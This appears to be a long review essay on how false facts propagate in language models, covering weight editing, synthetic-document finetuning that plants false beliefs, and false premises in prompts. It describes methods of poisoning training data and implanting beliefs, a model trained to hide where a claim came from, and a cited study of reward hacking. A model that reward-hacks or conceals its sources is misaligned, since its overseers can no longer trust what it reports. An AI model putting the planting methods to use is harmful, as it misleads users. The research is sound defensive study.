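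Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the measure and results on the preservation and relation specificity tests, which check whether an edit damages facts it should leave unchanged. Their results fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high overall correlation even if the measure predicts little within either. They also note that they have shown correlation, not causation.

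Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, looked for over-reach more directly. They compared facts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them. Edits mainly disturbed facts whose embeddings were similar to the edited fact's, even when the database showed no link between them. The best existing method they tested still badly affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. One ROME edit to a randomly chosen fact barely changed how well the model predicted other facts, but 50 edits made its predictions much worse, including for facts with no path to any of the edited ones. MEMIT caused little such damage even after 200 edits.

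### Where in the network the fact is needed

An edit can also fail because it changes the wrong layers. The model needs the false fact about Messi's club at the first hop to answer "Which league does Messi play in?" It needs the same fact at the second hop to answer "Which club does the best player of the 2022 World Cup play for?", because it must first work out that the player was Messi. The second question doesn't mention his name, so the key that the edit changed may never occur.

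Zhang and colleagues traced this process in GPT-J. When a question named its subject, early MLP layers supplied the fact at the subject's name. When the model had to work out the subject, information about it built up at the last token of the question and peaked at layers 15 to 17. Information about the answer peaked later, at layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the intermediate subject in the middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer, which shows that the model was using that subject to reach the answer.

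ROME and similar editing methods usually change early layers, so deeper layers keep the old fact. After an edit that changed Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, the model still answered "Madrid" when the question referred to Spain only as the home country of Pablo Picasso. On two-hop questions, PMET, another editing method, scored 64.3% when the edited fact was needed at the first hop and 2.9% when it was needed at the second.

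Zhang and colleagues then edited the deeper layers as well, using two-hop prompts to find the right values. On questions that needed an edited fact only at the end of the chain, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. Using two-hop prompts to edit only the early layers did not help, and using ordinary prompts to edit the deeper ones helped only slightly.

RippleEdits does not show the same asymmetry. On GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 37.9% on the compositionality test that puts the edited fact at the first hop and 37.7% on the one that puts it at the second. Repetition of the planted answer could have raised the second score, and GPT-2 XL may work differently from GPT-J.

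He and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by making the same kind of ROME edit at four depths in GPT-J. They used two-hop questions from MQuAKE, with the edited fact at the first hop in 240 questions and at the second in 359. Their prompt encouraged immediate answers.

| Edited layer | Correct when the edit is at hop 1 | Correct when the edit is at hop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
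| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |

The two columns move in opposite directions, as the hop-by-layer account predicts. Late edits would probably have done better at the second hop if they had still worked when the question was reworded. When He and colleagues rephrased the question about a planted second-hop fact, the model gave the new answer 79.7% of the time after an edit at layer 5 but only 28.1% after one at layer 20. This is at least partly because the similarity between a subject's keys in the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, so the subject in a reworded prompt often failed to trigger a late edit.

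Writing the fact into six layers at once raised second-hop accuracy to 39.8% but damaged the model. On a separate test of whether similar subjects kept their true facts, the model scored 17.0, compared with 76.3 after an edit at layer 5, and its text became much more repetitive. The edits to five and six layers spread the false fact furthest and did the most damage, so an attacker using this method would face the same trade-off.

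Strong edits to the first hop sometimes made the model stop at the planted intermediate answer instead of continuing to the final one. He and colleagues counted how often the right final answer would have ranked first if the intermediate answer had been excluded. This happened on 29.8% of questions after an edit at layer 5 and 55.8% after the six-layer edit, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model. In 46% of cases, the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens, so the edit had outweighed the true fact without erasing it.

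### Evidence against a strict order of hops

The hop-by-layer account fits longer chains less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MQuAKE questions that the models had answered correctly. To find how early in the network each fact becomes readable, they copied hidden states into a second prompt and checked which people, places or things the model then described.

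On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable at around layer 4 or 5, and the answer at around layers 8 to 10. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the order reversed. The final answer was readable at the end of the question by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name only by layer 5.6. A model that worked strictly one hop at a time could not reach the answer before the facts it depends on. GPT-J's four-hop averages did not show this reversal, but they cover only 42 questions.

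Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. To test whether the early answers matter, they corrupted the early hidden states at the end of the question. This lowered the probability of the right answer more than corrupting the subject's name did in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3. The proposal remains unproven because the clearest reversal and the clearest sign that early answers influence the result come from different models.

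The hop-by-layer account still fits the edits tested so far, because those experiments mostly used two-hop questions, where Liu and colleagues also found the usual order. In longer chains, a model might get its old answer directly from the wording of the question, without using the edited fact. It would then still give the true answer even though no step had corrected the false premise, and rewording the question might lead it to give a false one.

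Storing the facts in the right order of layers is also not enough by itself. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled each fact but did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without written reasoning. If layer order had been the only obstacle, they should have answered some of these questions, because about half the pairs would have been in the right order by luck. The researchers then forced Llama 3 8B to learn the first facts in its earlier layers and the second facts in its later ones, but it still failed.

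The same models could combine the two facts when both appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They could often combine a new fact with one they already knew even when the two did not appear together. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. These experiments used ordinary training, which changes far more weights than a rank-one edit. Synthetic document finetuning applies ordinary training to many varied documents about a single claim.

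### When nobody can say what should follow

All these scores depend on an answer key, but many invented facts have no correct one. Hase and colleagues raise this as the problem of many possible worlds. For example, an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots does not settle which country they share. The problem is worst for severe edits. If the Moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought cheese home and passed it off as rock, or much of the history of the solar system might have gone differently. The definition of R(δ) assumes a single world after the edit, but these edits leave several possible.

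Even where the facts are clearer, the right conclusion can depend on what else the model has learned. If an animal turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but it is hard to say by how much. Two models with different background knowledge could reasonably give different answers after the same edit.

This problem appears in the benchmarks' own examples. Under the relation specificity test, Prince's mother should stay the same. But Cohen and colleagues' explanation of how they generate questions includes a rule that siblings share a mother, which would make Nicholas Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. Either answer is defensible, as is a third in which Carminowe is a half-brother. In MQuAKE's WALL-E question, the expected answer assumes that James Watt still works at the University of Glasgow. But Watt died in 1819, and if he had created a film released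 in 2008, it is unclear who his employer would be.

Both benchmarks deal with this by changing the edited fact and holding the rest of Wikidata fixed. This convention is workable, but it means a propagation score measures agreement with the convention. Some of the models' "unknown" answers, which count as failures, may have been the most sensible replies, though nobody has measured how many.

However, edits generalised poorly even in a simplified setting where the right answers were known exactly. Hase and colleagues generated sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a language model on them from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by fixed rules, to the same data. The Bayesian model gave the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from those targets.

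The uncertainty matters less for studying a corrupted premise than for an editor who wants every consequence to be right. If a model answered Emeryville before the edit and now answers Beijing, the edit made the answer false, whatever would be true if Watt had made the film. The uncertainty does matter when someone has to decide whether a changed answer counts as reach or over-reach. If the edited model gives Prince a new mother, the answer is false, but whether the premise implied it depends on which of Cohen and colleagues' two rules applies.

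## A false fact learned from many documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that models can combine new facts from the same training document, so documents can teach some of the connections that a weight edit leaves out. For example, a match report that mentions Messi, Liverpool and the Premier League links his club to his league. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on thousands of such texts.

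### From one description to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false facts this way. One was that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, when in reality 59% of them voted against doing so. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the Kansas description, the amendment passes by 52% to 48%, rural turnout is unexpectedly high and a six-week abortion ban takes effect at once.
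2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then think of specific documents of each type and write them.
3. Have the model criticise and revise each document, mainly so that it agrees with the description and supports the claim clearly.
4. Mix 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. Train an existing chat model to predict the next token throughout the mixture, as in its original training.

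Slocum and colleagues also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document but did not train the model to produce the tag. The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up Kansas when a user asks about something else. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

Describing a whole world also settles some questions that an edit to a single fact leaves open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might or might not change, and the description can specify which.

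### Why variety matters

To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety made little difference when they asked the model directly about the false claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related reasoning.

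This is probably because paraphrases mostly teach a model to recite the claim in one setting. Suppose a recipe, a safety manual and an equipment catalogue all assume that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To predict each text, the model has to connect the temperature to other things, such as baking times, burns or oven wear. It can then reach the false fact from more topics than it could after an edit tied to one subject.

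But varied documents may state more of the consequences outright. The Kansas description mentions the six-week ban, so a model that later reports the ban may be recalling it rather than inferring it. Answers to questions on topics far from the documents are better evidence of inference. For instance, training on the false law of gravity affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

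### Four classes of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They grouped the claims by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | None, because the model's training text ends before the event |
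| Before knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

The researchers compared document training with two other methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and they kept the one that worked best for each claim. For weight editing, they split each description into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT.

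Each method received a score for belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. Belief depth has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally as it represents true statements.

### Spread into tasks and estimates

Three tests measured how far a claim spread: practical tasks, questions about causal implications, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from several assumptions. For the false baking temperature, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hotter ovens wear out.

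After either prompting or document training, the model used the false claims in all three kinds of answer, though less reliably in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. AlphaEdit largely failed, and adding more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help. The results for events after the cutoff are harder to interpret. The real events were often surprising, so even the unedited model often favoured the false claim that they had not happened.

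These tests do not give a rate of decay per hop, because nobody counted the hops in the Fermi estimates and the scoring rules differed between tests. The judge, another language model, usually counted an answer about causal implications as true if the answer did not mention the false claim. In practical tasks, the judge marked generic answers as ambiguous, and the researchers left them out.

The scores also measure whether the falsehood entered the model's reasoning, not whether it changed the conclusion. In one published example, the false claim was that traders unconsciously set prices according to Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked for the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. The document-trained model cited the false research and estimated about $66 million, including money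 from research partnerships. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which did not use the claim. One example cannot show how often a model cites a false claim without it much affecting the answer, but scores of this kind may overstate the claim's influence.

False claims spread less consistently in a smaller experiment. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, describes training two Llama 3 models on documents about three false claims. The author used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to estimate the probability the model gave to related statements. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probabilities for related statements rose for all three claims. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they clearly rose for only one. After training on the false baking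 instructions, the larger model's probability for the claim itself rose by 0.38, while its average for 20 related statements fell by 0.02.

Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models accepted false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The test questions were about the claims themselves, so the two results are compatible. A larger model may accept a falsehood more readily and still apply it to fewer related statements.

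Distance from the training topics may matter for opinions too. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations affected answers less as the questions moved further from those topics, but still affected results on a test of gender bias.

### Resistance to challenge and longer reasoning

A false claim can spread widely and still be easy to dislodge. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained models then believed the false claim only slightly less, while the prompted models believed it much less. In a published example about the Kansas vote, the document-trained model still said the amendment had passed, but the prompted model correctly said it had failed.

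In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The document-trained models mostly kept the claim, often defending it with details from the invented description, while the prompted models often abandoned it.

The difference probably comes from what each method leaves in the weights. A false statement in the prompt leaves the true fact available, so the model can follow the prompt when the user asks for oven code and return to what it learned in training when someone asks what is true. Slocum and colleagues got a similar pattern by telling a model to pretend that a claim was true. The model answered ordinary questions as if the claim were true, but did so much less when told to scrutinise its answer. When a false answer would have caused harm, it also gave up subtle claims and false recent events more readily than the document-trained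 models did.

Longer reasoning did not remove the implanted claims either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before answering, on six false claims, then used four methods to make it reason for longer. They also told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other facts. The extra reasoning made almost no difference, and the model switched between the true and false claims partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer, it noted that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began repeating itself, so the result may not hold for models that make better use of long reasoning.

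Evidence from outside the model worked better. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But when the search returned the false account, even the original model, which had never been trained on the claim, often accepted it. The correction worked largely because the models accepted what the search returned, which also makes them vulnerable to false documents.

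### Why egregious falsehoods stay brittle

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find errors in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The training had made the false formula easy to produce without removing the model's other knowledge of physics, which the model can still use when asked for criticism. Dustin Johnson's supposed decision about a golf league conflicts with far fewer facts the model has learned, so the model has less to check it against.

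Training implanted a claim more successfully when the original model already found it plausible. Before this training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in belief after training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also reports that implausible claims are harder to implant.

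Training on more documents partly makes up for a false claim's low plausibility. Models usually came to believe false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious ones kept rising up to 40,000. Cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the amount of training held fixed, lowered belief in one egregious claim, about a supposed convention in software development, from 80% to 50%. The same cut did not lower belief in the more plausible claims. Plausible falsehoods are therefore easier for an attacker to plant, and readers are also less likely to notice them.

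### A model that accepts whatever is in a tag

Document training normally needs a new run for each set of false facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They wanted to use it in safety tests, for example to see how a model behaves when it believes a test scenario is real.

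Their method, prompt-conditioned finetuning, trains a model on documents about many different false facts. Each document follows a prompt that states its false fact inside the tag, and the model learns to write as though the tagged fact were true. The researchers then put a new false fact in the tag and use the model as an ordinary chatbot.

A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source, either in its answer or in its reasoning. On simple questions about facts absent from training, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. The starting rate leaves out most cases in which the original model went along with a false fact, because it almost always cited the prompt when it did so.

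Simple questions mostly test the claim itself, so these figures do not measure how far it spreads into other reasoning. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the new model used false facts nearly as often as models trained separately on each one, except when the facts concerned events after the knowledge cutoff. Some of the inferences were short. For example, given the false fact that Apple was founded in 1995, the model took the year to be 2023 and calculated the company's age as 28.

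The training also removed a cue that helped readers know to check a claim, which was its attribution to the prompt. The trained models often stated the claim as fact, without attributing it to the prompt, and invented support for it. In one test, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user pointed out that Apple's own history gives Cupertino and 1976. A trained version of OLMo-2-7B replied that a rebranding in 2006 had caused the confusion.

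The method worked less well on facts from other sources. On false claims from RippleEdits and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the belief rate on simple questions was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. Size also mattered. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of tagged facts after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

After the model endorsed a false fact, the user twice said that reliable sources contradicted it. The trained Qwen3-8B still endorsed the fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on a single fact resisted this push-back better.

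Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour, to make the model act on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the share that survived push-back to 55%. But the reward closely matched their main measure of belief, and they caution that the model might have learned to hide the source of a claim without believing it any more deeply. The measure can be misleading, as in one failed run at a higher learning rate, where the belief rate reached a perfect 1.0 but the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning.

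For this reason, they also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal states into words, and found little sign that the trained model represented the tagged facts as false.

### Changes beyond the planted claim

Document training can also make a model bring up the subject of a false fact where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that an advisory panel had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model then brought up Relyvrio when someone asked for advice about a career in healthcare policy. The tag and web pages, which are meant to reduce this problem, made such intrusions less common but did not eliminate them.

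The effect can extend to unrelated claims. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called "orrenite". On average, the original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact gave them 34.3%, and their confidence in real things did not fall. The model trained to follow tagged facts gave the invented things 11.6%.

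The forum post's probe results showed a similar blurring of true and false statements. In the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model, plainly true statements scored 0.88 higher on average than plainly false ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on false claims cut the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, while training on travel-booking conversations left it unchanged. But training on mathematics problems also cut it, to 0.75, so the falsehoods may not be the only cause.

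### False claims in ordinary training data

Most attackers cannot finetune a developer's model, but they can publish web pages that the developer may later collect as training text. Synthetic document finetuning only partly shows how those pages would affect the model. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false documents made up half of the final training mixture. In a model's original training, they would make up a far smaller share and appear alongside true accounts that contradict them. The 2,000 to 10,000 documents that usually sufficed in these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how many an attacker would need.

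In the experiments, attributing the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference to how persuasive the documents were. Agreement between the documents and direct support for the claim mattered more. An attacker might therefore gain more from many consistent pages than from a few that imitate a trusted source.

Warning labels did little to stop the models from learning false claims. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even when it listed exactly what was false. When asked, the original model easily identified the labelled documents as untrustworthy, but it still learned their claims during training. Developers would therefore do better to remove such documents than to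 label them.

Training on documents can also change what a model does. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in how its tasks are scored, without demonstrating the behaviour. This training could make the models exploit such flaws either more or less often.

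A model can repeat a false claim from its training data without using it elsewhere, so a study of such claims has to test more than repetition. Suppose researchers plant a false claim that a drug is safe during pregnancy. Asking the model whether the drug is safe tests only whether it learned the claim. To see whether the claim affects the model's advice, they could ask it to plan a pregnant patient's treatment without naming the drug in the prompt.

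## A false premise stated in the prompt

Anyone who can type a question can put a falsehood in the prompt, whereas putting one in a model's weights requires training or direct access to them. The weights usually still contain the true fact, so how far the falsehood spreads depends on whether the model uses the user's statement or its own knowledge at each step.

### Why a claim can pass for an instruction

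Developers train chat models to do what users ask, but a user's message often mixes requests with claims without marking which is which. Suppose someone writes, "Messi's at Liverpool now, so find me a hotel near his next home match." A model may look for hotels in Liverpool without correcting the claim. If the user writes "use distance = speed ÷ time", the message is both a claim and an instruction, so a model that corrects the equation has to depart from the instruction.

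Yamin and colleagues point out that developers also reward models for agreeing with known facts. This makes it harder for models to reason from a premise that contradicts those facts, even when the user wants them to. The same model can therefore accept a user's mistake but reason poorly when a user asks it to assume something false.

### Wrong equations in mathematics questions

Feng and colleagues measured the first of these failures with 400 mathematics questions, 100 from each of four standard collections. GPT-4 wrote correct equations for each question, and GPT-4o-mini then introduced the kinds of errors people make, such as changing a number or an operator. In one example, the task is to find the fiftieth term of a sequence that rises by equal steps, where the second term is 2 and the ninth is 30. The fiftieth term is the first term plus 49 steps, or 194. Using 53 steps instead gives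 210.

The researchers first ran each model once without the wrong equations and kept only the questions it answered correctly, so that they would not blame the equations for errors the model would have made anyway. They then sampled five answers to each of those questions with the wrong equations and five without. Without them, accuracy was 98.03% for GPT-4o-mini and 71.73% for Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy was below 100% because models do not always give the same answer twice, and Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, had probably got some questions right by luck the first time.

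The wrong equations lowered the accuracy of all eight models in the main experiment. The smallest relative drop was 12.64%, for GPT-4o-mini (from 98.03% to 85.64%), and the largest was 65.70%, for Mixtral 8×7B (from 76.92% to 26.38%).

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning in 400 responses. The models tried to correct the user in 14.50% of cases and got the correction right in 9.75%. In 41.75%, at least one step followed a wrong equation. In at least 43.75%, the model did neither and presumably solved the problem its own way. The final answer may be right in these cases, but the user still has the wrong equation and may use it again. The 41.75% is approximate because human annotators agreed only moderately about which responses had followed a wrong equation.

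### Telling the model to follow or to correct

The researchers also tried telling models either to follow the user's equations or to point out and correct any errors. The table gives accuracy for five models. Two of them are from a later set of four models that reason at length before answering.

| Model | No wrong equations | Wrong equations | Told to follow them | Told to correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
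| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 26.8% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 32.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 82.5% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.2% | 33.6% | 33.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 98.2% | 84.6% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Feng and colleagues base their instruction-following explanation on the similarity between the second and third columns of figures. This is weak evidence for GPT-4o-mini, whose behaviour hardly changed when it was told to follow the equations. It still got 82.5% of the questions right, which it could not have done if it had consistently followed that instruction.

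The default prompt was already close to an instruction. After a worked example with correct equations, it introduced the equations as ones that "can be used to solve the problem". A user who wrote "I think the formula might be" could get a different response.

DeepSeek-R1 fits the explanation much better. Its accuracy was the same whether or not the prompt told it to follow the equations, but rose by more than 43 points when the prompt told it to correct them. It could evidently find many of the errors, but mostly did not correct them unless told to.

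The eight models in the main experiment gained much less from the same request. Five of them improved, but all eight were still 10.02% to 72.20% below their accuracy without the wrong equations. For the four reasoning models, the shortfall was 4.30% to 19.97%. Question difficulty did not significantly affect how much accuracy the eight models lost.

The request made models object more often but not much better at finding the error. They attempted a correction in 83% of all responses and got it right in 48.25%. In the remaining 34.75%, they attempted a correction but left some errors in place or introduced new ones. Llama-3.2-1B attempted corrections in 51.50% of its responses, up from 2.25%, and nearly all of them were wrong, which probably explains why its accuracy fell when it was asked to check.

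### Early and late correction

Feng and colleagues next wrote the first step of the answer themselves for three Llama 3.2 models, replacing each wrong equation with the right one, and let the models continue from there. The 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 77.2%, compared with 88.4% when there were no wrong equations. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 46.6%, compared with 71.7% without wrong equations. Substituting different wrong equations, or declaring the original ones correct, helped the larger models far less and lowered the smallest model's accuracy.

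They then inserted the right correction at various points after the model had begun writing its solution. Corrections in the first tenth of the steps worked best, and accuracy fell the later the correction came. For the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth could be worse than no correction.

This is probably because correcting an equation does not recalculate the numbers already derived from it. If the model has written that the fiftieth term is 210 and a correction then changes the formula from 53 steps to 49, the next step can still use the 210. Even an immediate correction leaves the wrong equations in the prompt, where they can influence every later step, so it is not surprising that none of the three models recovered fully.

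### Training a model to correct first

Based on this result, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step of the answer corrected the user's equations.

| GPT-4o-mini | No wrong equations | Wrong equations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.03% | 85.64% |
| Told to correct errors | 96.13% | 88.21% |
| Finetuned | 95.31% | 95.11% |
| Finetuned and told to correct errors | 95.71% | 95.68% |

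The original model answered 98.03% of questions correctly when they contained no wrong equations. Its accuracy fell by 12.4 points when wrong equations were added, and finetuning and instruction together recovered about 10 of those points, bringing it to 95.68%. Feng and colleagues describe this as only 0.03% below the accuracy without misinformation, but they are comparing it with the finetuned model, which had become less accurate on questions without wrong equations.

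With both in place, the model attempted a correction in every response that contained wrong equations, and 80.37% of its corrections were right. But all the training examples contained wrong equations too, so the model may have learned to correct any equations it receives. Anyone using this method would need to test it on correct equations as well.

The gains may also be smaller in other settings. Feng and colleagues report that the same approach raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 71.47% to 75.64%. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to examine the premise of questions about images before answering, which raised its recognition score from 75.9% to 79.5%.

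### Premises that look sound until a later hop

A model can find a wrong equation by checking the prompt first, because the user has written it out. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 questions in which the false premise is harder to see. One asks which Iranian wrestler won the men's 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The model must work out that this was Rio in 2016 before it can see that no Iranian won that event there. Iran's only freestyle gold in Rio went to Hassan Yazdani, at 74 kg.

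The wording doesn't reveal the false premise, because Iran often wins wrestling medals and Nemati did carry the flag. A check of the prompt before any reasoning would probably miss the error, so the model has to check again after each hop. The answer options encourage the mistake because they are Yazdani, two other successful Iranian wrestlers and "I do not know".

Shafiei and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku draft the questions from Wikipedia pages on ten subjects in each of seven countries. One reviewer then selected questions and often rewrote them, and a second checked that each contained a falsehood. The right response is "I do not know". The researchers then asked models that chose this response whether they were unsure or thought the question contained false information, because a model that lacks the facts has not detected the falsehood.

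| Model (February 2025) | Chose "I do not know" | Gave a false premise as the reason | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 23% | about 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% | about 8% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% | about 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% | under 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 1% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5% | 6% | under 1% |

The second figure is presumably a share of the "I do not know" answers rather than of all questions, because GPT-4o's second figure is higher than its first. The last column is the product of the two figures on that assumption. By this count, the best model recognised about one false premise in nine. Random guessing among the four options would pick "I do not know" 25% of the time, and four of the six models chose it less often.

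Part of the failure may come from the format, because "I do not know" is an odd choice for a model that has detected an error in the question. But when the researchers asked for a written explanation with each answer, the four models tested this way still scored between 18% and 46%, so the answer options don't fully explain the failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead is hard to interpret because a model from the same family drafted the questions.

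MultiHoax does not pair its questions with one-hop versions, so its results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the extra hop. Some of its false premises are also visible in the question's wording. For example, one question asks about football clubs that have won the FIFA World Cup, a competition for national teams.

### False-premise scores for newer models

The models tested in MultiHoax are well out of date. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models from late 2025 on 350 questions about quantum computing that rest on a false premise, such as that Shor's algorithm can solve every NP-complete problem (it factors large numbers and solves some related problems). Claude Opus 4.5 rejected the premise 65.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.1%. On 350 ordinary questions that asked for an explanation, the same models scored 79.7%, 81.4% and 75.4%.

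The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty. Comparing older and newer models is more informative. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17 points on the ordinary questions but by less than 9 on those with false premises. Better knowledge of the subject seems to help a model reject a false premise, but less than it helps the model explain the subject.

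Differences in training can matter more than size. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small model that runs on users' devices. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for some property of a thing that does not exist, the model made up an answer 69.1% of the time. The rate was about 26% for a comparable Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. The on-device model wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

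### When the user wants the false premise followed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023) tested reasoning from hypothetical premises by changing a basic assumption in each of 11 tasks. They had models add numbers in base 9 (where 25 + 17 is 43), judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and draw conclusions from premises rewritten to contradict common sense. GPT-4 did consistently and substantially worse than under the usual assumptions, though models beat chance on most of the tasks.

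Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the changed assumption. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18. A model that passes this check but still answers 42 to the sum has accepted the premise and then stopped applying it during the calculation.

This makes it harder to measure how far a false premise spreads. If the premise had been a user's mistake, the answer 42 would look like a correction, even though the model had not detected the error. On another question, the model might follow the false premise to the end. An explicit rejection of the premise is therefore better evidence than a true answer that a model has detected the falsehood.

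Yamin and colleagues found that accuracy on hypotheticals about cause and effect falls to near chance when the premise contradicts a model's stored facts. Accuracy fell less when the premise was merely new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. With premises of this kind, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 60% and 75% on questions like whether rain improves Timmy's health.

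Some of the failures on contradictory premises may come from ambiguous questions. One premise was that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question was whether rain promotes cactus growth. The intended reasoning is that rain expands deserts and cacti grow in deserts, so rain promotes cactus growth. But it is reasonable to ask what else would have to change if rain expanded deserts, which is the problem of many possible worlds again.

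Finetuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new premises to about 90% but hardly helped with contradictory ones. To find out why, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on an invented set of linked facts, then finetuned them to use a premise from the prompt. They tested three kinds of question:

- The premise changes the first hop. If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
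- The premise changes the second hop. If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?
- The premise is irrelevant. If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?

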